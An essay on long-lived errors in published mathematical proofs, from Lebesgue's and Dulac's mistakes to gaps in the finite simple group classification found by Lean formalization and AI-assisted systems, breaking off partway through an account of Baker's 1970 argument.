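In a 1905 memoir Lebesgue wanted to show that if a reasonable equation F(x, y) = 0 defines y as a function of x, that function is reasonable too. "Reasonable" here means a Baire function, one that we can obtain from continuous functions by repeatedly taking limits. On the way Lebesgue stated that the projection of a Borel set is a Borel set. The projection of a rectangle is an interval, so it seems enough to check that projection respects unions and intersections. It does respect unions. For intersections, Lebesgue relied on the rule that if each set in a sequence E₁, E₂, E₃, … contains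 the next, then

projection of (E₁ ∩ E₂ ∩ E₃ ∩ …) = (projection of E₁) ∩ (projection of E₂) ∩ (projection of E₃) ∩ …

This rule is false. Let Eₙ be the strip of points with 0 < y < 1/n. Every strip projects onto the whole x-axis, so the intersection of the projections is the whole axis. But no point lies in all the strips, so the projection of their intersection is empty.

Writing out what each side means shows the mistake. A number x belongs to the right side if for every n there is some y with (x, y) in Eₙ, and that y may change with n. It belongs to the left side only if a single y works for every n. For closed and bounded sets the two conditions are equivalent, because the changing values of y must accumulate at some point, and that point works for every n. The rule therefore holds for the sets people usually draw.

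Mikhail Suslin, a student of Nikolai Luzin in Moscow, noticed the error while studying the memoir. In 1917 he announced that some Borel sets in the plane have projections that are not Borel. Showing this is much harder than refuting the rule, because the strips above don't disprove Lebesgue's lemma, as the empty set is Borel. A reader could have rejected the proof with one line about strips without knowing whether the lemma was true.

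Lebesgue's main result was correct. Suppose that for every x the equation has exactly one solution, y = f(x). The set of x for which f(x) lies in a given interval is the projection of a Borel set, and so is the set of x for which it does not. Suslin proved that a set is Borel if it and its complement are both projections of Borel sets, which is what Lebesgue needed. Projections of Borel sets, now called analytic sets, became a subject of their own.

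### Dulac's zero expansion

A polynomial vector field gives each point (x, y) of the plane a velocity whose two components are polynomials in x and y. A particle that follows these velocities may return to its starting point and repeat the same closed path forever. If no other closed path lies close by, the path is a limit cycle. In the second part of his sixteenth problem, David Hilbert asked for the largest number of limit cycles that a field of a given degree can have. Dulac claimed something weaker, that each field has only finitely many.

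In *On the monograph "Finiteness Theorems for limit cycles"*, Yeung (2024) retraces the argument. If a field had infinitely many limit cycles, they would have to crowd together somewhere. Several reductions show that this could only happen next to a polycycle, a closed circuit made of equilibrium points and the paths between them. A particle that starts on a short line across the polycycle, at a small distance s from it, goes round once and crosses the line again at a distance Δ(s). Its path is closed if Δ(s) = s, so the question is whether Δ(s) − s can be zero at infinitely many separate points as s shrinks to 0.

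Dulac expanded the difference in terms of s and log s. If any term is non-zero, the first such term outweighs all later ones when s is small, so the difference is not zero and there are no closed paths nearby. For the case where every term is zero, Dulac concluded that the difference is zero too. Every nearby path would then be closed, so none would be isolated, as a limit cycle must be.

The second conclusion doesn't follow. The function e^(−1/s) is positive for every s > 0, but as s approaches 0 it becomes smaller than any power of s, so every term of its expansion is zero. The function e^(−1/s) sin(1/s) also has a zero expansion, and it equals 0 at s = 1/π, 1/(2π), 1/(3π) and so on. If the difference behaved like that, infinitely many limit cycles would accumulate at the polycycle, which is what Dulac had to rule out.

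Functions of this kind do arise from polynomial fields. Yeung's standard example has dx/dt = x² and dy/dt = −y. A particle that starts at x = s and y = 1/e takes a time of 1/s − 1 to reach x = 1. Over that time y shrinks to e^(−1/s). A circuit can pass one such equilibrium forwards and another backwards, with an ordinary map such as s + s² in between. The combined map is

s / (1 − s ln(1 + e^(−1/s)))

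which is roughly s + s²e^(−1/s). Its expansion in Dulac's terms is just s, but it is not equal to s. Checking a formula numerically, which *Some instructive mathematical errors* recommends as a routine precaution, would not have been much use here. At s = 0.02 the map differs from s by less than 10⁻²⁵.

Dulac's mistake has the same form as Lebesgue's. A zero expansion means that for every n, the difference is smaller than sⁿ once s is below some threshold, which may depend on n. For e^(−1/s), the threshold is about 0.028 when n = 10 and about 0.0015 when n = 100. If one threshold worked for every n, then for any fixed s below that threshold and below 1, the difference would be smaller than every power of s, so it would be zero. On the usual modern reading, Cauchy's 1821 theorem on sums of continuous functions fails for the same reason, because the number of terms needed for a given accuracy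 can depend on x.

The inference is valid for analytic functions, which equal the sum of their own power series near the point in question and include most of the functions a working analyst meets. A century earlier, Cauchy had published an example where it fails, so a specialist would have known one. To catch the gap, a reader had to stop at one short inference in the middle of much difficult work on expansions and ask which theorem justified it. Yeung (2025), in *Dulac's Theorem Revisited*, calls the inference an "unproved statement". According to the timeline in *Limit cycles of planar vector fields* (2018), Yulij Ilyashenko noticed the gap in 1981 while lecturing on the problem, by which time the proof had stood for 58 years.

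### Whether anyone has since proved Dulac's theorem

Ilyashenko soon repaired the proof for the simplest case, in which no equilibrium on the polycycle is the slow kind that produces e^(−1/s). The return map then extends to a large region of the complex numbers, and within that region a map with a zero expansion must be the identity. Yeung describes this case as the only result in the subject "that has not been questioned".

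Jean Écalle and Ilyashenko published independent proofs of the general theorem in 1991 and 1992, both much longer than Dulac's. In 2018, *Limit cycles of planar vector fields* still treated the matter as settled, on the grounds that the new proofs had filled the gap and Dulac had been right in principle. By then, Ilyashenko had begun to publish a digest of a revised version of his proof in *Finiteness theorems for limit cycles* (2016).

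At a conference in 2021, Ilyashenko announced a flaw in his proof. His argument that the first term outweighs the rest requires real coefficients, but his expansions have complex ones, so a leading term might oscillate. For example, the real part of s^i is cos(ln s), which is zero infinitely often as s approaches 0. Ilyashenko had made the expansions real by averaging each function with its mirror image across the real axis. This gives real values, but it can destroy the property that only the zero function has a zero expansion. Like Kempe, Ilyashenko could achieve two things separately and assumed that he could achieve both at once.

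Yeung, who had set out in 2020 to make the proof more accessible, then found another mistake. Ilyashenko's monograph wrongly claims that a certain combination of functions and their derivatives always stays within a particular class. Yeung gives an explicit counterexample and concedes that the point "may seem banal at a glance", but the existence of a leading term depends on it. Dulac had mishandled expansions that are zero. Yeung found that Ilyashenko treats those correctly but makes an error with expansions that are not zero. Yeung was able to repair the proof for one simple family of polycycles beyond the case already settled, and *A maximum modulus theorem for functions admitting stokes phenomena* (Palma-Marquez and Yeung, 2025) has since covered further special cases.

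Nobody has found an error in Écalle's proof. But according to Yeung, mathematicians in the field have not absorbed it, and after thirty years no one had extracted an accessible, detailed version. Yeung only conjectures that this can be done without new difficulties. Yeung also thinks that having two accepted proofs held the subject back, because partial results got less attention than they deserved. If so, accepting the proofs did harm even though the theorem is probably true.

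Mathematicians in the area now describe the theorem's status differently. *A note on Hilbert 16th Problem* (2024) mentioned the possible gap and said that its results do not depend on the finiteness theorems. *Some new criteria for the uniqueness of limit cycles in Rayleigh--Lienard systems* (October 2026) called the proofs by Ilyashenko and Écalle "proposed". A month later, Liu, Qin and Sun credited both men with proving the theorem in *A power lower bound for the Hilbert numbers* (2026). They also cited a new paper by one of them, Jihao Liu, that follows Écalle's route.

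*Hierarchical Melnikov Realization* (2026) records that at the end of August 2026 it was still open whether, for each degree, one finite bound covers every field of that degree. OpenAI's October release contains a 160-page proof that such a bound exists, a stronger result that would also settle Dulac's claim. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, reports that this proof does not rely on the finiteness theorems of Écalle and Ilyashenko, and that OpenAI cites the gap Yeung found and claims to have repaired it. The accompanying Lean code covers only a companion result about a special family of fields. Xie singles out the claimed repair, and 80 pages that check the conditions for the main method, as needing detailed examination. Until specialists have done that, or have worked through Écalle's proof in full, the case that Ilyashenko settled first is the only one everyone accepts as proved.

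## Errors in what a proof cites, assumes or leaves out

Some wrong proofs would pass a reader who checked every written step perfectly, because the error is in what the proof cites, assumes or leaves out. The proof may cite a false theorem or misquote a true one. Its author may claim that a method covers more than the proof shows, overlook a case, or state the theorem without a condition that the argument needs.

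| Kind of flaw | Where the fault lies | How a reader could find it |
|---|---|---|
| False or misquoted citation | In another paper, or in the difference between that paper and the quotation | Look up the cited result and check it |
| Extension asserted without proof | In an argument that nobody wrote down | Write the argument out |
| Missing case | In a situation the proof never mentions | List the cases independently |
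| Missing or misstated hypothesis | In the difference between what the theorem states and what its proof uses | Try the statement on unusual examples, or trace each condition through the proof |

The kinds can overlap, since a wrong citation may lead an author to miss a case.

### False theorems and misquoted ones

Number theorists often study a problem one prime at a time. For each prime p they use the p-adic numbers, a number system that contains the ordinary fractions and treats a number as small when it is divisible by a high power of p. In 1933 Wilhelm Grunwald published a theorem about combining information from different primes. It implies that if a fraction is an nth power in the p-adic numbers for all but finitely many p, then it is the nth power of a fraction.

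For n = 8 this is false. The number 16 is not the eighth power of a fraction, because its real eighth roots are √2 and −√2. But

x⁸ − 16 = (x² − 2)(x² + 2)(x² − 2x + 2)(x² + 2x + 2)

and the roots of the last two factors are ±1 ± √−1. So 16 has an eighth root in any number system that contains a square root of 2, −2 or −1. Modulo an odd prime, the product of two non-squares is a square. If neither −1 nor 2 is a square, their product −2 must be one. A square root modulo an odd prime p leads to a square root in the p-adic numbers, so 16 is an eighth power there for every odd p. The claim does hold for every n that is not a multiple of 8, so a reader who tried n = 2, 3 and 4 would have found nothing wrong.

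Shianghao Wang, a student at Princeton, discovered this in 1948. Wang also refuted Grunwald's main claim, that one can prescribe how a cyclic extension behaves at any finite set of primes. A cyclic extension is a larger number field whose symmetries are all repetitions of a single one. The claim fails because 2 does not stay prime in any cyclic extension of the rational numbers of degree 8. Every such extension contains a quadratic field in which 2 already factors. In the quadratic field with √17, for example, 2 is the product of (5 + √17)/2 and (5 − √17)/2.

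George Whaples had published a second proof of Grunwald's theorem in 1942, which was also wrong. John Tate, then a fellow student, later recalled that everyone was astonished. The students had heard one of the two proofs in a seminar and noticed no error. Someone reading a paper that only cited Grunwald had even less reason to suspect one, because the citation was accurate and the theorem was famous.

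Jan-Erik Roos's 1961 theorem is about problems that have a solution at every finite stage but may have no single solution that works for all stages at once. For example, for every n, some whole number x makes 3x + 1 divisible by 2ⁿ, but no single x works for every n, since 3x + 1 would then have to be 0. Algebraists describe such problems with a sequence of groups A₁, A₂, A₃, … and a map from each group to the one before. They use another group, written lim¹, to measure how solutions at the separate stages can fail to combine into one. If lim¹ is zero, the solutions combine.

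For ordinary groups, lim¹ is zero whenever the sequence satisfies the Mittag-Leffler condition, which requires that, for each n, the image of Aₘ in Aₙ stops shrinking as m grows. The proof builds a solution by choosing one element after another. Roos claimed that the same holds in every abelian category in which infinite products behave well. An abelian category has the same rules for maps, kernels and quotients as ordinary commutative groups, but its objects need not have elements to choose. In Amnon Neeman's 2002 counterexample, a sequence in such a category satisfies the condition, but lim¹ is not zero. Bernstein quotes Neeman's introduction, which puts the word "theorem" in quotation marks throughout.

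Norbert Roby misquoted a true result in a proof about divided powers, which give a meaning to expressions such as Tⁿ/n! in number systems where division by n! is impossible. *A Formalization of Divided Powers in Lean* (2025) traces the detailed study of the commutative case to Roby's papers. Roby built an algebra in which all these expressions exist. A standard fact about it, the base change isomorphism, is that changing the coefficients after building the algebra gives the same result as changing them before. *Formalizing Polynomial Laws and the Universal Divided Power Algebra* (2025) reports that Roby misquoted this isomorphism when proving Lemma 8, which was part of the proof that the algebra has divided powers.

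Antoine Chambert-Loir ran into the error in 2024 while translating the theory into Lean for Kevin Buzzard's project on Fermat's Last Theorem. Wheeler (2024) relays a *New Scientist* report headed "Mathematicians found – and fixed – an error in a 60-year-old proof", but Bernstein dates Roby's paper to 1976. A reader could have found the mistake by comparing the quoted isomorphism with the original, but few readers do this for a standard fact they know or think they know.

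### Gödel's last sentence

In 1933 Kurt Gödel published a method for deciding whether a logical formula of a certain form is true under some interpretation. The formulas contain no equality sign and begin with any number of "there exists" quantifiers, then two "for all" quantifiers, then any number of "there exists" quantifiers. Gödel wrote in the paper's last sentence that the method also works for formulas with equality, but he gave no argument.

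A formula without equality cannot distinguish one object from several exact copies, so anyone constructing an interpretation can add as many copies as they like. With equality, a formula needs only two "for all" quantifiers to forbid copies. For example, "for all x and y, if x is a king and y is a king, then x = y" allows at most one king.

In the 1960s Stål Aanderaa noticed that Gödel's argument does not carry over to formulas with equality. Another argument might still have worked, but in 1984 Warren Goldfarb proved that none can, because with equality these formulas can encode problems that no program can decide. Gödel's remark had gone unrefuted for 51 years, and for about thirty of them nobody had publicly questioned it.

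In *Major screwups in mathematics* (The Universe of Discourse, 2008), Mark Dominus could not at first name a false theorem that mathematicians had long accepted because of a flawed published proof. Grunwald's and Roos's theorems both qualify. Gödel's remark, which Dominus later wrote about, was also false and long accepted. Strictly speaking, it isn't a case of an accepted but wrong proof, because Gödel gave no proof of it. Logicians had only a correct proof of a closely related theorem and Gödel's word that it extended.

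An expert who has just followed a long proof can usually sense which changes would leave it valid. Writing "the same method works" saves several pages of writing and several hours of reading, but a reader who wants to check the remark has to do the work the author skipped.

### Cases that nobody had covered

Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are for whole numbers. The classification theorem lists all of them: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups, sixteen families related to matrices, and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. The proof supposes that a simple group is missing from the list, divides the possibilities into cases, and shows in each case that the group is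 on the list after all.

One case in the classification of finite simple groups covers the quasithin groups, which, roughly speaking, resemble small groups of matrices over fields whose size is a power of 2. Geoffrey Mason announced a treatment of them in 1980, and in 1983 Daniel Gorenstein declared the classification complete. But Mason's long manuscript was unfinished and had serious gaps, and he never published it. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith proved the case in 2004, in two volumes totalling 1,221 pages.

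Even careful reading of the published articles would not have revealed this gap, because it was not in any of them. To find it, a reader needed a complete list of the cases with a reference for each, and then had to notice that one reference led to an unpublished, incomplete manuscript. Some specialists knew this well before 2004, but the classification was still accepted as a theorem. Solomon's *On Finite Simple Groups and Their Classification* (1995) still presented it as the combined result of theorems published mostly between 1955 and 1983.

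Aschbacher wrote in 2004 that, to his knowledge, the new work closed the last gap, so that "for the moment" the classification was a theorem. But Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon later had to repair another omitted case, which involved covering groups of M₂₂, one of the sporadic groups (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, *FORMATHEORIA*, 2026). A covering group of M₂₂ is a larger group that becomes M₂₂ when we treat certain elements that commute with everything as the identity.

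The omission came from a wrong number. The largest covering group has 12 such elements, counting the identity, but a 1966 paper gave the number as 3 and its 1968 correction gave 6. Pierre Mazet found the right value in 1979. The possible covering groups correspond to the divisors of this number, so anyone relying on the value 6 would consider 1, 2, 3 and 6 and miss 4 and 12, even if they handled every case on their list correctly. Harada and Solomon published the missing case in 2008, and it produced no new simple group.

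### Conditions missing from the statement

A theorem may be false as printed even though its author had a correct one in mind. Often the proof uses a condition that the statement omits, and readers supply it without noticing. Such mistakes are common enough that Castillo-Ramirez gives a missing hypothesis as the standard example of a small error in a published paper. They become easy to notice when someone translates the literature into Lean, which requires every condition to be stated.

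Nie and colleagues built an AI-assisted system, FormaTheoria, and used it to translate part of the classification. They gave the system three books, and it identified twelve other books and papers that the translation also required. One of the defects they list is in a lemma from Thomas Peterfalvi's book on the odd order theorem (every simple group with an odd number of elements is cyclic). Part of the lemma is valid only if a certain subgroup has an odd number of elements, but the statement omits this condition.

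Bertram Huppert's 1967 textbook misstates a theorem by Leonard Dickson that lists the subgroups of PSL(2, pᶠ), a group built from 2 × 2 matrices over a field with pᶠ elements, where p is prime. One entry in the list combines a subgroup of pᵐ elements with a cyclic group of t elements. Let d be 2 if p is odd and 1 if p = 2. Huppert requires t to divide both (pᵐ − 1)/d and pᶠ − 1. This puts the factor d in the wrong condition, since t should divide both pᵐ − 1 and (pᶠ − 1)/d.

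The smallest group affected is PSL(2, 9), which has the same structure as the group of even permutations of six objects. One of its subgroups has six elements, with pᵐ = 3 and t = 2. It consists of the permutations that rearrange objects 1, 2 and 3 in any way, and also swap 4 and 5 when needed to make the permutation even. The correct conditions allow this subgroup because 2 divides both 3 − 1 and (9 − 1)/2, but the printed ones exclude it because 2 does not divide (3 − 1)/2. When f = 1 or p = 2, the two versions agree, so the simplest examples don't expose the mistake. FormaTheoria found counterexamples and referred the problem to people, who worked out the correct statement.

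Comparing two books isn't always enough to catch a mistake of this kind. The proof of the odd order theorem sorts certain subgroups into five types. In a book by Helmut Bender and George Glauberman, one clause of the definition of type I has the group M in place of a smaller group H, and Peterfalvi's book repeats the error. FormaTheoria stalled on a proposition that depends on this definition, and a person found the error by reading the proposition's proof.

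Two correct books can also use different definitions. Bender and Glauberman require another property of type I subgroups to hold for every subgroup of a certain kind, while Peterfalvi requires it for only one. An author who moves from one book to the other relies, knowingly or not, on a standard theorem that makes the two requirements equivalent. For the groups known as Suzuki 2-groups, Peterfalvi's definition is stricter than Graham Higman's. Results about Higman's groups therefore apply directly to Peterfalvi's, but applying results about Peterfalvi's groups to Higman's requires a difficult theorem that Higman proved later. Someone who reads only one of the texts has no reason to look for the difference.

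Axiom finished formalizing the whole classification of finite simple groups in Lean in October 2026. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, count 715 papers and books in the project. Most of the errors found were misprints, wrong table entries and dropped hypotheses, but Axiom called 34 departures from the published record "noteworthy".

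One of Axiom's counterexamples is to a lemma in Aschbacher and Smith's work, which closed the quasithin gap. As 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026) explains, the lemma states that two quantities are equal, but for SL₂(5), a group of 120 matrices, one quantity is 1 where the equation requires 2. Replacing the equation with an inequality makes the lemma true.

The most consequential false claim was in John Walter's 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) defines "unbalanced" in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. Let t be an element of a group G that is not the identity but gives the identity when applied twice, and let C be the subgroup of elements of G that commute with t. G is unbalanced if, for some such t, the largest normal subgroup of C with an odd number of elements is not contained in the largest normal subgroup of G with an odd number of elements. The group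 of even permutations of seven objects is unbalanced. Let t swap 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. The rotations of 5, 6 and 7 commute with t and form a three-element normal subgroup of C, but the whole group has no normal subgroup of odd size except the trivial one.

Walter's argument takes a group from a certain family and a symmetry of order two, and assumes that the simple groups extracted from the part the symmetry leaves fixed also belong to the family. Axiom's counterexample starts from PSL₂(49), whose matrices have entries in a field of 49 elements. Raising every entry to the seventh power is a symmetry of order two, and the part it leaves fixed contains PSL₂(7), which is not in the family. To catch the mistake, a reader had to test the assumption on a small and rather special member of the family that the written argument doesn't single out.

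### Damage to later work

Several of these errors did little harm because later authors needed only a weaker statement than the false one. Peterfalvi applies the faulty lemma only where the subgroup is already known to have an odd number of elements. In 1932 Richard Brauer, Hasse and Emmy Noether proved a theorem about division algebras over number fields. Division algebras are systems like the quaternions, where division works but the order of multiplication can matter. Their proof needs cyclic extensions like those in Grunwald's theorem, but these only have to be large enough at the chosen primes, rather than exactly as prescribed there. Such extensions do exist, so Wang's counterexample doesn't affect the theorem on division algebras.

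In 2006 Roos rescued most of the 1961 theorem by proving that it holds if the category also has a set of generators, meaning enough objects to tell any two different maps apart. Categories of modules, which are among the most common in algebra, have a set of generators. Authors who had used the theorem in such a category had reached a true conclusion from a false result.

Gödel's remark came closer to doing damage. In 1962 Dana Scott showed how to translate any formula with only two variables into one of the form Gödel had studied. If the original formula contains equality, so does the translation, and deciding the formula this way relies on Gödel's remark. Michael Mortimer proved by other means in 1975 that formulas with two variables and equality are decidable, so the result no longer depended on the remark when Goldfarb refuted it in 1984.

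Roby's conclusion was also correct. *Formalizing Polynomial Laws and the Universal Divided Power Algebra* gives a correct proof that starts in a setting containing all fractions, where dividing by n! causes no difficulty, and reaches the general case by taking a quotient. Bernstein notes that Buzzard also alluded to errors in the obvious alternative reference, a 1978 book appendix on the same subject by Pierre Berthelot and Arthur Ogus. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic finished in 2026 took a different route from Buzzard's project. According to Xena's *FLT*, it follows a 1995 exposition of the argument by Wiles and Taylor.

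Much more depended on the classification. For 21 years, mathematicians in other fields used it as a theorem while one case, whose proof eventually took 1,221 pages, was still open. If Aschbacher and Smith had found a new simple group, every result that relied on the list would have needed rechecking. They found only known groups, but nobody could have been sure in 1983 that they would.

Two of the errors Axiom found did break later steps. Aschbacher and Smith use their false equation later in the proof, so correcting it to an inequality was not enough, and Axiom had to extend an earlier argument to cover the affected cases. Walter's proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem also needed a replacement for its false claim. Axiom consulted the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and an idea from Solomon's 1976 work led to a new theorem that filled the gap. Axiom's mathematicians later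 found a shorter argument, based on the older literature, that didn't need the new theorem. The Unbalanced Group Theorem and the classification are both true, but anyone who had relied on Walter's proof alone had no valid argument for either.

In the title of his 1976 paper announcing a new sporadic group, Zvonimir Janko wrote that the group contains "the full covering group of M₂₂". The covering group it contains would be the full one only if the wrong number for M₂₂ were correct.

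The clearest damage in Bernstein's list comes from a 1970 argument by the analyst Irvine Noel Baker about functions that have a complex derivative everywhere in the complex plane but are not polynomials. Baker's argument implied that for at least one of any two separate regions without holes, the points that such a function sends into the region form a disconnected set. Other authors used the same reasoning to extend his result. Julien Duval then noticed a flaw, and in 2018 Lasse Rempe-Gillen and Dave Sixsmith showed that the claim is false, so nobody can repair the argument. They also summarized the other papers affected.

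## How long errors lasted and how they were found

The wrong proofs in the table below stood for 7 to 75 years, with a median of 19. "Shown wrong" gives the year someone first showed that the argument or its conclusion fails, even if nobody yet knew which step was wrong.

| Claim | Published | Shown wrong | Years | Kind of flaw | Route of discovery | Was the claim false? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
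| Kempe: four colours are enough for any map | 1879 | 1890 | 11 | False step | Counterexample to the method | No |
| Fedorov: list of convex solids with identical rhombic faces | 1885 | 1960 | 75 | Missing case | Counterexample | Yes |
| Lebesgue: functions defined by an equation | 1905 | 1917 | 12 | False step | Careful reader | No, but a lemma was |
| Dehn: Dehn's lemma | 1910 | 1929 | 19 | False step | Use in related work | No |
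| Dulac: finitely many limit cycles | 1923 | 1981 | 58 | False step | Careful reader | Probably not |
| Grunwald: cyclic extensions | 1933 | 1948 | 15 | Missing case | Counterexample | Yes |
| Kravetz: symmetries of surfaces | 1959 | 1974 | 15 | False step | Conflicting result | No |
| Roos: when lim¹ is zero | 1961 | 2002 | 41 | Missing hypothesis | Counterexample | Yes |
| Baker: completely invariant regions | 1970 | 2016 | 46 | Missing case | Careful reader | Unknown |
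| Roby: divided powers | 1976 | 2024 | 48 | Misquoted result | Formalization | No |
| Walter: Unbalanced Group Theorem | 1986 | 2026 | 40 | False step | Formalization | No |
| Kapranov and Voevodsky: strict ∞-groupoids | 1991 | 1998 | 7 | False step | Conflicting result | Yes |
| Voevodsky: a lemma for motivic cohomology | 1993 | 2000 | 7 | False step | Careful reader | Yes |
| Rogaway: security of OCB2 | 2004 | 2018 | 14 | Unmet condition | Attack | Yes |
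| Aschbacher and Smith: an equation in the quasithin case | 2004 | 2026 | 22 | False step | Formalization | Yes |

Errors lasted a median of 15 years in the seven false claims and about 30 years in the eight others. We would expect errors in false claims to be found sooner, since nobody can refute a true theorem, but the groups are so small that choosing a few different cases would change both medians. The results also depend on when we count an error as found. If we count Kapranov and Voevodsky's proof as lasting until someone located the bad step, it lasted 29 years instead of 7, and the overall median rises to 22.

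### Errors that nobody has found yet

The table includes only errors that have been discovered, so we cannot infer from its median of 19 years how long a typical error lasts. Formalization projects exposed three of the fifteen errors between 2024 and 2026, after 22, 40 and 48 years. The same table compiled in 2023 would have listed only the other twelve, whose median is 15 years.

A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose mathematicians accept 1,000 wrong proofs in one year, and each undiscovered error has a 2% chance of being found in every later year. After 20 years, about 67% (0.98²⁰) remain undiscovered and 332 have been found. A historian who looked only at those 332 would report a median time to discovery of nine years, although finding half of the 1,000 takes about 35 years and about 133 remain undiscovered after a century.

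Real errors aren't all equally likely to be found. A famous proof has many more readers than an obscure one, which may have none, and people tend to find the easiest errors first. The remaining errors are therefore probably harder to find than the early discoveries suggest.

People also remember errors that lasted, which biases the table in the other direction. *Some instructive mathematical errors* recounts that a journal had accepted Hans Rademacher's proof of the Riemann hypothesis for its May 1945 issue, but Rademacher withdrew it at the last moment after Carl Siegel found a flaw. In his lecture slides *Univalent Foundations*, Voevodsky (2014) recalls that Andrei Suslin found a mistake in an important 1986 paper by Spencer Bloch soon after it appeared. The repair replaced one paragraph with 30 pages and did not become public until 1993. Including every short-lived error would lower the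 table's median, but nobody knows by how much.

### Testing the statement and testing the argument

A counterexample to a theorem refutes every proof of it without showing where any of them goes wrong. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced an AI-found counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomial maps that dates from 1939. Fortune (2026) reports that others had verified it by the next morning. The counterexample refutes any proof that covered three or more variables. Anatoli Vitushkin had earlier looked for the gaps in published proofs one at a time. A counterexample to the argument itself, like Heawood's map, is more informative because it shows where the proof fails.

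When two proofs conflict, at least one must be wrong, but the conflict alone doesn't show which. In two *Annals of Mathematics* papers on the same question about four-dimensional geometry, Zhang answered no in 1994 and yes in 1999. Kravetz's case was clearer because a later result contradicted a specific step in his proof. That step required Teichmüller space, whose points represent the possible geometries of a surface, to be negatively curved, and in 1974 Howard Masur proved that it is not. Steven Kerckhoff proved the theorem Kravetz had claimed in 1980.

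Sometimes an error comes to light when someone uses a false result to prove something much bigger. In 2021 Léo Agélas submitted a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that extended an identity from a 2016 journal article by Vassilev-Missana. The identity is equivalent to

2/ζ(s) = 2 − 2P(s) + P(s)² − P(2s)

where ζ(s) is the sum of 1/nˢ over all positive integers n, and P(s) is the same sum over primes only. In *Some instructive mathematical errors*, Brent describes trying to understand Agélas's proof and finding that the identity is false. At s = 2 the left side is about 1.2159 and the right side about 1.2230. Anyone could have checked this with a short program, but Brent had a reason to look, because a famous conjecture now depended on the identity. A numerical check like this tests only the statement.

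A reader who checks each step of a proof can find an error even when the proof's consequences look correct. In 1992–93, Voevodsky wrote a paper on motivic cohomology, a tool for studying the solutions of polynomial equations. Several groups studied the paper in seminars from 1993 onwards and used it in their own work, but none of them noticed that a key lemma was false. Voevodsky discovered the mistake only in 1999–2000, when he lectured on the paper while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. A weaker lemma turned out to be enough for every application, so later results could all be true without revealing the error.

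Formalization tests a proof's argument only if the formalizers follow that argument. It also exposes gaps that may be harmless. Fortune's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026) reports that Axiom Math's system flagged an assumption that Robert Aumann had stated but not proved in a 1976 paper. The economist Scott Kominers had taught the theorem dozens of times. An unproved assumption may still be true, so this case does not belong in the table.

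### Kapranov, Voevodsky and Simpson

Alexander Grothendieck proposed that homotopy types carry the same information as ∞-groupoids. The homotopy type of a space records the features that survive stretching and bending. An ∞-groupoid is an algebraic system of points, paths between points, deformations of one path into another, deformations of those deformations, and so on. The rules for combining these pieces hold exactly in a strict ∞-groupoid, but only up to a further deformation in a weak one. In 1991 Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published a proof that strict ∞-groupoids, which are much easier to work with, are enough to describe every homotopy type.

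Simpson, in *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids*, argued in 1998 that they are not enough even for the surface of an ordinary sphere. The argument starts with the path that stays at one point, and with two deformations, a and b, of that path into itself. We can combine a and b side by side, written a·b, or one after the other, written a∘b. In a strict system these operations satisfy

(a·b)∘(c·d) = (a∘c)·(b∘d)

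Let e be the deformation that changes nothing. Then

a∘b = (a·e)∘(e·b) = (a∘e)·(e∘b) = a·b

a∘b = (e·a)∘(b·e) = (e∘b)·(a∘e) = b·a

and so a·b equals b·a exactly. In an actual space, a·b and b·a are equivalent only because we can slide one deformation past the other. On a sphere, sliding a all the way round b is not equivalent to leaving both where they are. A strict system replaces the sliding with an equation and so loses this information.

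Mathematicians already knew similar results, but only for a narrower kind of groupoid or for the standard way of turning a groupoid into a space. Kapranov and Voevodsky had used a different construction. Simpson assumed only that the construction preserves certain basic invariants called homotopy groups, a property Kapranov and Voevodsky had claimed for theirs. So if two propositions in their paper were true, its main conclusion was false.

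Voevodsky was nevertheless sure until the autumn of 2013 that the 1991 paper was right. He and Kapranov had considered a similar objection themselves and had convinced each other that it did not apply. Simpson could not say where their mistake was, so the mistake might have been in Simpson's paper. Voevodsky also blames trust in reputations. Other researchers had doubts and stopped using the result, but nobody challenged Kapranov and Voevodsky.

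In 2005, *Weak identity arrows in higher categories* still reported Simpson's conclusion as being that one paper or the other contained an error. In 2017, *Non-unital polygraphs form a presheaf category* reported that most people seemed to accept that Simpson was right, but that the location of the mistake was still unclear. Hadzihasanovic (2020), in *Diagrammatic sets and rewriting in weak higher categories*, proved a version of the first half of the 1991 argument, which meant that the fatal error was in the second half. The error is a sentence in the proof of Lemma 3.4, which states that a sequence of elementary moves, such as moving brackets or collapsing trivial pieces, always leads from one diagram to another. Hadzihasanovic gives a counterexample. It took seven years to refute the theorem, 22 to persuade Voevodsky, and 29 to find the false sentence.

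Another of Kapranov and Voevodsky's 1991 claims, a theorem about building diagrams from many-dimensional solids, lasted even longer. *Framed Polytopes and Higher Categories* (2025) gives counterexamples to it. Outside the research literature, *Homotopy type theory*, an undated page about a research programme, still describes Grothendieck's conjecture as proved by the pair, even though their main theorem has been refuted.

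A formal proof checker can settle a dispute of this kind quickly. In the discussion thread *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, skybrian quotes Kevin Buzzard's account of an AI-generated counterexample from July 2026 that answered a 60-year-old question of Grothendieck's. Buzzard declined to read the twelve-page argument and asked for a Lean version, which arrived four hours later. He needed less than five minutes to confirm that the formal statement matched the intended claim and that the proof compiled, so nobody had to find an error in anyone else's paper before believing the result.

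### Baker's argument and its copies

In a three-page 1970 paper, Baker claimed that a non-polynomial function f with a complex derivative everywhere cannot have two separate completely invariant regions. A region is completely invariant if it consists of exactly the points that f sends into it.

As Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith (2018), in *On connected preimages of simply-connected domains under entire functions*, explain, Baker took two separate regions without holes, G₁ and G₂, and supposed that for each one the points that f sends into it form a single connected set. The argument then runs as follows:

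1. Choose a straight segment from a point z₁ in G₁ to a point z₂ in G₂, so that f sends two different arcs onto it.
2. Join the two arcs at one end by a path that f sends into G₁, and at the other end by a path that f sends into G₂. After some trimming, the four curves enclose a bounded patch.
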